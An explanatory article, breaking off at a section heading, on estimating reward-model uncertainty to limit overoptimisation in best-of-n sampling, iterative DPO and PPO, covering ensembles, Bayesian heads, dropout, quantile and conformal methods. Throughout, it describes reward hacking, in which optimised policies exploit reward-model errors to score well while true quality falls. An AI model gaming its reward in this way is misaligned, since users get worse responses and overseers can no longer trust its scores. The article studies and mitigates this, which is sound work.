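# Using reward-model uncertainty in best-of-n sampling, iterative DPO and PPO

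## What are best-of-n, iterative DPO and PPO, and why does maximising a learned reward go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would like more. Developers train it on human or AI judgements and then use it in place of the judges, because no team of people could grade the millions of responses used to train a language model. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

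Three common procedures use a reward model's scores. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) retrain the policy to produce higher-scoring responses. All three favour responses that score highly, but reward models make mistakes, so the procedures can end with bad responses that score well. Using reward-model uncertainty means estimating how wrong each response's score could be and relying less on the doubtful scores.

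### Where the score comes from

In a game such as Go, the reward comes from winning. Writing has no such signal, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) conclude in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the reward for a language model has to come from data. Usually an annotator provides this data by comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer themselves (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

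To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model makes the chance that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73 percent and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

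−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over all the comparisons, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The network itself is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to every score leaves this loss unchanged, because the two f(x) terms cancel in the gap (r(x, y⁺) + f(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + f(x)). The data therefore fix the scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another don't show which response is better. Two reward models can also give the same response scores of 1 and 6 while ranking the responses to every prompt identically. The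 difference between two models' scores therefore can't be read as a sign of uncertainty until these constants are accounted for.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is the simplest of the three methods. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, and the only setting is n.

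Even so, the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the ones the policy would give on a single try. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the new distribution, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is there than under the original policy, and average. For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank the policy's possible responses by score and let u be a response's position in the ranking, so that u = 0.99 means it outscores 99 percent of them. One draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

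KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further nat of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers give it as the exact value. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as is normal for long free-form text. The paper also shows that the best-of-n response gets a higher reward-model score than a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80 percent for n = 4.

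### Iterative DPO

DPO starts from an objective that it shares with PPO. The policy π should earn a high score while staying near a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π from π₀)

The number τ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ), divided by a total Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. The total runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward through the policy:

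r(x, y) = τ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. It is the free constant again, and it cancels as soon as the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ( τ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − τ log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Minimising it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with no reinforcement learning and no separate reward model.

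A single round of DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative DPO adds a reward model to label new ones. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt, the reward model ranks them, and a high-ranked and a low-ranked response become the chosen and rejected members of a pair. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next round. Implementations differ on whether the reference policy stays fixed or is updated between rounds.

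One wrongly ranked pair among thousands can do disproportionate damage in DPO, because the gradient of the loss gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's current probabilities go against its label. Suppose the policy already favours the better response by a gap of 2, in the units of the loss. The pair's weight is 0.12 if the reward model ranked it correctly and 0.88 if it ranked it the wrong way round, which is about seven times as large.

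### PPO

PPO optimises the same objective by sampling responses to a batch of prompts from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. It subtracts the KL term, τ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), from each score, so a response that has become much more probable than it was under the reference policy needs a higher score to compensate. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward. PPO then makes responses that do better than predicted more probable and the others less probable.

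The "proximal" in PPO refers to keeping each update small. PPO compares each new probability with the one before the update and stops rewarding any change beyond a set range, say 20 percent either way. The updated policy then generates new responses and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues list as drawbacks that the repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, the KL term needs tuning, and the results depend heavily on the quality of the reward model.

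### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of what happens when the reward model is wrong. Tracking true quality as a policy was optimised would have taken far more human labels than the researchers could pay for, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

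The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, flattened, and then fell. This is overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own pair of values. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it also fit their later results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller β and so lost less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

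One example is their riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The fall in gold score is therefore an average across questions, and the score for a single question can go back up as n grows.

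In these PPO runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping earlier. This result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The PPO curve also fits those results well.

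More preference data raises the highest gold score that best-of-n can reach, but a small gain takes many more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse.

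### Why selection finds the errors

Part of the explanation also applies to business decisions, where analysts rank options by estimates that contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be good, but its estimate is also likely to be too high.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. With n = 10, the highest-scoring response has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. These averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77 with n = 100, and to 4.58 and 2.29 with n = 1,000. On average, half of the winning score is error, so the overestimate grows with n even though the reward model's errors average zero across all responses.

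But true quality still rises in this example. Gao and colleagues derived the same result in general form and, since their gold scores fell, correctly concluded that independent noise alone could not explain the fall. They attributed most of it to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better, and selection will then pick answers far longer than any the annotators saw.

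In a modified example, 90 of 100 responses are of a familiar kind, with true quality 0 and a scoring error of standard deviation 0.5. The other 10 are of an unfamiliar kind, with true quality −1 and a scoring error of standard deviation 2. The highest scorer comes from the unfamiliar ten about three times in four, so best-of-100 gives an average quality of about −0.75, much worse than the −0.1 from picking a response at random.

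Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, identified which kinds of error have this effect. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, increasing n never lowers quality. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, quality rises at first but eventually falls back to that of a random response. If the errors are largest on bad responses, even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than a random response, as in the example. These failures may not show up in average accuracy, because at n = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. In one simulated case that failed, the reward model still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

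Best-of-n does not always get worse as n grows. Gui and colleagues examined real reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering several subjects, and found that failures were rare and all occurred in writing code. Thirty-two is small compared with the values of n in the experiments above, and these tests would have missed a decline that starts at 500. Still, the results suggest that failures are less common than the 2022 curves imply.

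Retraining the policy adds a further problem. PPO and iterative DPO start each step from the policy that the previous step produced, so over many steps the policy's responses can become very different from the text on which the reward model was accurate. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the original policy would write, however rarely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme case from outside language modelling. A model that is accurate and well calibrated on its data recommends a treatment at the edge of the range, where data are sparse, and the entire predicted benefit is illusory.

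### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be unsure about a response for two different reasons, and only one of them goes away with more data.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a reward model has been trained only on comparisons about everyday questions in English, its score for a proof in algebraic topology could be far too high or far too low. Training it on a few thousand comparisons of proofs would bring the score closer to reflecting whether mathematicians would actually approve of the proof.

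Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the preferences themselves. If a hundred people compare a two-line and a two-page answer to a question about mortgages, perhaps fifty will prefer each. A thousand more votes would give a more precise estimate of that split but wouldn't reduce the disagreement. Liu and colleagues observe that the standard Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences, so it can't represent who disagrees with whom.

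An ordinary reward model does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It may give two responses equal scores because annotators are divided, or because its training data contained nothing like either response. The distinction matters for the failures described above because a score that correctly reflects divided opinion contains no error for selection to exploit. The unfamiliar ten in the example do damage because their scores are wrong, and epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should flag them.

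One remedy is to trust the score less where the reward model is uncertain. The KL term does this only crudely, because it penalises every move away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model has good data there. An uncertainty estimate could be more selective. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for instance, subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before best-of-n selects the highest. In the example with 100 responses, subtracting twice the standard deviation of the error takes 1 point off each familiar response and 4 points off each unfamiliar one. Best-of-n then selects one of the ten unfamiliar responses about one time in twenty instead of three times in four. If those ten had been the best responses rather than the worst, the same subtraction would have rejected most of them. This method also requires both standard deviations, which the example assumed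 were known but a reward model with a single output does not provide.

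## How can a reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

Some methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty measure how much a response's score would change if training had gone slightly differently, which mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty. Others train the model to output a range of plausible ratings for each response, which mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Some work with ordinary comparisons, while others need people to rate each response on a scale.

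### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of k reward models for the same task. Each one scores the response. The mean of the scores serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

u(x, y) = √( (1/k) Σᵢ ( rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y) )² )

The models' scores end up close together where training data are plentiful, because all the models have to fit the same comparisons. Where data are missing, the scores depend on chance differences in training, so they diverge. If annotators split evenly over a kind of response and there are enough votes, every model learns the same even odds, so the annotators' disagreement doesn't make the scores diverge. The spread of the scores therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty.

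The models in an ensemble must differ, or they would all give the same score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They did not split the data among the models, because training on less data makes every model worse.

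All five of those models started from the same pretrained language model, which limits how much they can differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 were nearly equal in accuracy. The smallest models averaged 65.8 percent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the responses the others picked, so an ensemble built from them will understate the uncertainty.

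Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, and even five fine-tuned copies take a lot of memory. A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. An adapter of this kind often has less than 1 percent of the original model's parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared the sizes of three designs. Here M is the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in an output layer and A the number in an adapter:

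| What differs between members | Parameters for k members | Five members, M = 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | k(M + L) | 35 billion |
| The output layer | M + kL | just over 7 billion |
| The output layer and a LoRA adapter | M + kL + kA | under 7.4 billion |

Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with an ensemble of whole models, because they would have had to load all of them during training. For the LoRA ensemble, adapters worked poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first fine-tuned the entire network on part of the data and then trained the adapters on the rest.

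Sharing a network saves memory but makes the members more alike. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the spread of scores in an ordinary LoRA ensemble measured uncertainty poorly, which they attributed to the similarity of its members. They therefore stack the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix and add a term to the training loss that favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If four members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 2 when they are all at right angles. Because this term acts on the weights, it makes the adapters differ but doesn't guarantee that their scores will differ on responses the training data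 don't cover.

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, instead gives each member a small multi-layer output network. It penalizes each network's distance from its own random starting weights, which keeps the members different from one another.

### Centring the scores

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores distorts the standard deviation across the ensemble. If one ensemble member gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6, the standard deviation is 2.5 for each response, even though both members prefer the first response by one point. Using the lowest score in the ensemble as a cautious estimate also fails, because the lowest score always comes from the same member.

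Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

The penalty is zero when the two scores in a pair add up to zero. Both models in the example would move towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation would fall to about 0. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook it.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, avoided the problem in another way. They used the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that one summary would beat another. The constants cancel in these probabilities. This gives an uncertainty for each pair, which is useful for choosing pairs to label or to use in DPO, but PPO needs an uncertainty for each single response.

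### Predicting a spread for each rating

The constant doesn't arise if the reward model learns from ratings on a fixed scale. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates each response separately on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a new final layer. For each attribute, this layer outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. Predicting the logarithm keeps s positive whatever number the network produces. μ and s define a normal distribution for the attribute's rating, and URM treats the attributes as independent. A weighted sum combines the attribute scores into one reward. The weights are either fixed in advance or produced by a small network called a gating layer.

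URM's uncertainty is the unweighted sum of the attributes' variances, s₁² + s₂² + …, so uncertainty about verbosity counts as much as uncertainty about helpfulness, even if verbosity barely affects the reward.

Lou and colleagues tried two training losses, and only one of them gives s a clear meaning. With squared error, the model draws a score at random from its distribution, r = μ + αs, where α is a standard normal number. The loss is the squared distance from the human rating R. Since α averages 0 and α² averages 1, the average loss over many draws is

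E[ (μ + αs − R)² ] = (μ − R)² + s²

Any spread adds to the loss. The derivative with respect to log s, where s is the standard deviation, is 2s². This is positive for every response, so training pushes s down whether or not the annotators agree. In practice, s fell to around 0.01. Lou and colleagues suggest that the remaining spread reflects how familiar a response is. This is plausible because training shrinks s most directly on responses like those in the data, but the loss doesn't make s match any particular amount of uncertainty.

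Maximum likelihood instead adjusts μ and s to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, the loss for one attribute is

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A small s now lowers the first term but makes the second very large if the rating is far from μ. The derivative with respect to log s is 1 − (R − μ)²/s², which averages to zero when s² equals the average squared distance between the ratings and μ. If half the ratings for some kind of response are 0 and half are 4, maximum likelihood gives μ = 2 and s = 2, whereas squared error would give the same μ but an s close to 0.

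The fitted s includes every cause of error, though. If annotators agree perfectly about mathematical proofs but the model can't tell good proofs from bad ones, its s for proofs will be as large as if the annotators had disagreed. Treating s as aleatoric uncertainty assumes that the model has already learned everything there is to learn. s is also a prediction, so it may be wrong for responses unlike the training data.

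Lou and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, a public test with 2,985 pairs in which the reward model should score the chosen response above the rejected one. They began from two existing reward models, Skywork-RM and FsfairX-RM:

| Version | Built on Skywork-RM | Built on FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One output per attribute, no spread | 92.0 | 88.3 |
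| URM with squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| URM with maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The version of URM with a meaningful spread ranks responses slightly worse than the version with no spread. Lou and colleagues used maximum likelihood in their uncertainty experiments, so the model that filters responses is different from the one that scored 92.9, ahead of much larger models.

Lou and colleagues think squared error did better because the random draws act as noise and make training more robust. But part of the difference may come from averaging the weights of two models trained with different seeds, which raised the squared-error version's score. They used a single model for maximum likelihood because averaging made that version worse. The score of 92.9 also includes a gating layer whose training data turned out to overlap with RewardBench. Without that layer, the four category scores average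 92.6. They expect maximum likelihood to do better on data of more mixed quality than HelpSteer 2, but they give no results for such data.

### Combining several URMs

A single URM can predict a narrow range of scores that misses the correct one. To catch such cases, Lou and colleagues trained three URMs with different seeds, initial output layers and batches of data. They call the ensemble URME and measure its uncertainty in two ways.

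The largest reward gap is the highest of the three rewards minus the lowest:

u₁(x, y) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ( r⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y) − r⁽ʲ⁾(x, y) )

If three reward models give a response rewards of 3.1, 2.9 and 1.2, the gap between the highest and lowest is 1.9. This gap measures disagreement between the models, and so epistemic uncertainty. Adding a model can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a threshold chosen for three models would be too strict for five.

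The largest covariance norm uses the spreads that the URMs predict:

u₂(x, y) = maxᵢ ‖Σ⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y)‖_F

Here Σ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the covariance matrix of model i, with the attribute variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is therefore √(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …), and u₂ is the largest of the three norms. Lou and colleagues took the measure from earlier work on reinforcement learning, which used it to capture both kinds of uncertainty. But the formula doesn't include the means. If three URMs predict narrow ranges around 1, 3 and 5, u₂ is low even though their predictions disagree, while u₁ is high.

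### A Bayesian linear head

An ensemble samples a few of the reward models that training could have produced. If the trainable part is simple enough, a developer can calculate the spread of rewards across all of them. One such case is a fixed language model with a trainable linear head. The head computes the reward as r = θᵀz, where z is the language model's embedding of the prompt and response (a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers) and the weight vector θ is the only unknown.

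*RewardUQ* describes the calculation. Before training, θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ in every direction. After training, the weights that fit the comparisons well form a more complicated distribution. The Laplace approximation replaces this with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting θ, and takes its width from how sharply the loss curves there. A sharp curve means that even a small change in θ would fit the data much worse. The matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, is

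H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, with w = p(1 − p)

The sum runs over all training comparisons, and p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The covariance of θ is H⁻¹, which gives the reward a standard deviation of

u(x, y) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

A small example shows why u works as a distance from the training data. Let z have two components, let λ = 1, and suppose the responses in every training pair differed only in the first component. If the sum comes to 99 in that direction, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) gets u = √(1/100) = 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) gets u = 1 because no training pair has tested the weight on the second component.

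The annotators' choices hardly affect u. They enter only through w, which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.02 for a pair that the model predicts with 98 percent confidence. *RewardUQ* leaves w out to save computation, and u then depends only on which responses the annotators compared. A pair that divides the annotators lowers the uncertainty as much as a pair on which they all agree, so u measures almost purely epistemic uncertainty.

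The arbitrary constant for each prompt is also a problem here. H is built from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so any part of z that both responses share cancels out, and the comparisons provide no information about its weight. An unusual prompt can therefore raise u for all its responses without making it harder to tell which is best. For a choice between y and y′, a better measure is √( (z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′) ), in which the shared part cancels.

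The method takes little computation. With 4,096 components in z, H has about 17 million entries, but it needs to be inverted only once. Each new response then takes little more than one matrix-vector multiplication. However, the estimate depends on the fixed embedding. If the language model gives a flawed proof nearly the same z as a sound one, u will be small for both. *From Curiosity to Caution* also looks for unfamiliar responses, but uses the prediction errors of a separate network instead of a Bayesian calculation.

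*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, so the uncertainty also covers part of how the language model processes the text. Each reward again has a normal distribution. Developers can combine this method with an ensemble by applying the approximation to every member.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of uncertainty into one model. A random vector a describes how strongly a response shows each learned feature, and a random vector b, shared by all responses, holds the features' weights. The reward is aᵀb. Randomness in a represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and randomness in b represents what the model hasn't learned about the weights. All the values are non-negative, and the priors favour values near zero, so that the model relies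 on few features and ignores irrelevant ones such as length. The division between the two kinds of uncertainty comes from this design, because the comparisons don't show whether a wrong prediction resulted from ambiguous preferences or poorly learned weights.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so that a single network can be used in place of an ensemble. The network scores the same response K times, with different values set to zero each time, and the standard deviation of the K scores is the uncertainty estimate.

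*RewardUQ* tests a version with no separate reward model. It trains a policy by DPO and applies dropout just before the layer that outputs word probabilities. Each random dropout mask changes the probability of the response, π(y|x), and with it the implied reward, τ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). The earlier layers need to run only once per response, but training still involves the whole language model. The experiments with this method and with LoRA ensembles use models of up to 4 billion parameters, while those with fixed language models go up to 32 billion.

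The spread is supposed to be epistemic, but a linear head gives a reason for doubt. Suppose dropout removes each component of z with probability δ and scales up the rest to keep the average score the same. The variance of the score is then

δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ (θⱼ zⱼ)²

The size of the dropout variance depends largely on δ, which the developer chooses, and the formula doesn't include the amount of training data. Ten times as much data of the same kind would cut the variance of a Bayesian linear head to about a tenth, but the dropout variance would stay roughly the same once θ had settled. The dropout variance may still be higher for doubtful responses than for others, especially in deeper networks.

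### Quantile regression

URM's normal distribution has a single peak. If half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, URM predicts that ratings near 2 are the most likely, although nobody gave one. Quantile regression can describe this case because it doesn't assume the distribution has a particular shape. It predicts the value that 5 percent of ratings fall below, the value that 10 percent fall below, and so on. Here, the lower half of these quantiles would be close to 0 and the upper half close to 4.

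To learn the quantile at level t, the model minimises the pinball loss. For a prediction v and a rating R, this is

t · (R − v) if R ≥ v, and (1 − t) · (v − R) if R < v

At t = 0.9, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising the prediction v slightly reduces the loss by t per unit for each rating above v and increases it by 1 − t per unit for each rating below. These changes cancel when a fraction t of the ratings lies below v, which makes v the t-quantile.

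*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 percent, for each of 19 attributes. This takes 361 linear models, but they all use the same fixed embeddings from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, so that model processes each response only once. A gating network uses the prompt to assign each attribute a weight, and the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles gives the quantiles of the final reward.

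Dorka's method averages quantiles, which amounts to assuming that all the attributes rise and fall together, whereas URM treats them as independent. For two attributes with equal weights and equal normal spreads, Dorka's method makes the combined reward's spread 41 percent wider than it would be if the attributes were independent. Real attributes are probably somewhere between these two cases, since a correct answer is usually also more helpful, but a longer one need not be.

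Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. The existing reward model that supplied the embeddings scored 83.6, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning attribute ratings and little from predicting distributions. Dorka presents the distribution as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a full distribution, over discrete quality levels, but does not need costly ratings of individual responses.

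### Conformal intervals

Predicted quantiles can be wrong. Conformal prediction compares them with ratings the model didn't train on and adjusts the intervals between them until they contain the intended share of those ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 20 percent of the training data for this purpose.

In this method, the predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into K bins, each of which should hold an equal share of the probability. Each held-out response is assigned the smallest number m for which the narrowest block of m adjacent bins contains its actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90 percent, m̂ is the 900th smallest of these numbers. The interval for a new response is the narrowest block of m̂ adjacent bins, and its width is the uncertainty.

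If the new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. So it is among the lowest 900 at least 90 percent of the time, and in those cases the interval contains the rating. This holds even if the quantile model is poor, although the intervals may then be too wide to be useful.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new response could swap places with any held-out one without changing the probabilities. PPO breaks this assumption once it changes the policy, because the new responses no longer come from the same source as the held-out ones. Best-of-n breaks it even with a fixed policy, because the selected response is not a random draw. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy optimisation could make their intervals unreliable. The method can't recalibrate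 itself, because m̂ is a single number for the whole dataset and doesn't increase for unusual responses.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 percent is an average over all responses. Intervals could contain the rating 95 percent of the time for nine-tenths of responses and only 45 percent of the time for the remaining tenth, and still meet the target. If that tenth includes many inflated scores, selection will favour it. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the target for individual responses as the data grow, assuming that the predicted quantiles become accurate and that the ratings for each response have a single peak. The second assumption excludes responses that divide annotators evenly, which quantile regression can otherwise describe.

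### Distributions from ordinary comparisons

URM and the quantile models of Dorka and of Pan and colleagues need ratings, which many preference datasets lack. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn a distribution from comparisons alone. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s for each response, and extends the Bradley–Terry formula by averaging over the possible scores:

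P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = E[ σ(g) ], where g is normal with mean μ⁺ − μ⁻ and variance (s⁺)² + (s⁻)²

This average has no simple formula, so PURM estimates it from random draws of g. Changing an ordinary reward model this way takes a few lines of code.

The model is meant to learn the spread from its mistakes. Suppose it ranks a pair wrongly, with an average gap g of −2. With no spread, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 12 percent. If g has a standard deviation of 2, the probability rises to 23 percent, because some draws of g are positive. For a correctly ranked pair with an average gap of 2, the same spread lowers the probability from 88 to 77 percent. Maximum likelihood should therefore widen the spread where the model is often wrong and narrow it where the model is usually right.

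However, the code in the paper's appendix computes a different loss: it averages −log σ(g), whereas the formula takes −log of the average of σ(g). Because log σ(g) is concave, any spread in g raises the code's loss, whether or not the model ranked the pair correctly. For the wrongly ranked pair, a standard deviation of 2 lowers the formula's loss from 2.13 to 1.49 but raises the code's to 2.36. The code's loss therefore always shrinks the spread, as URM's squared error does. If Sun and colleagues used this code in their experiments, the spread did not arise in the way they describe.

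Even with the intended loss, comparisons provide only weak evidence about the spread. If annotators prefer one response 70 percent of the time, a reward gap of 0.85 with no spread fits perfectly, and so does a gap of about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2. Only patterns across many related pairs can help distinguish the two.

PURM doesn't use s directly as its uncertainty, because a standard deviation of 10 would be tiny if scores typically differed by thousands. Instead, it measures how much the response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart:

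BC = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

If both standard deviations are 1, the coefficient is 0.88 when the means differ by 1 and 0.14 when they differ by 4. A response's uncertainty is its average coefficient with a large sample of other responses, up to 10,000 during PPO.

This definition could miss the responses that matter most for overoptimisation. Suppose typical responses have μ = 0 and s = 1, and a strange one has an inflated mean of 6 and s = 2. The typical responses have an overlap coefficient of 1 with each other, but the strange one has a coefficient of only 0.15 with each of them. PURM therefore assigns it much lower uncertainty, even though its standard deviation is twice as large. The average also compares scores across prompts, where the arbitrary constants affect the result. Sun and colleagues still report that a penalty based on this overlap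 delayed reward hacking in PPO.

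## Do these estimates pick out the reward model's mistakes?

Rejecting uncertain responses helps only if the reward model makes more mistakes, or worse ones, on those responses. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two responses 80 percent of the time and gives every choice a probability of 80 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so no confidence threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct choices.

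### Does disagreement in an ensemble go with error?

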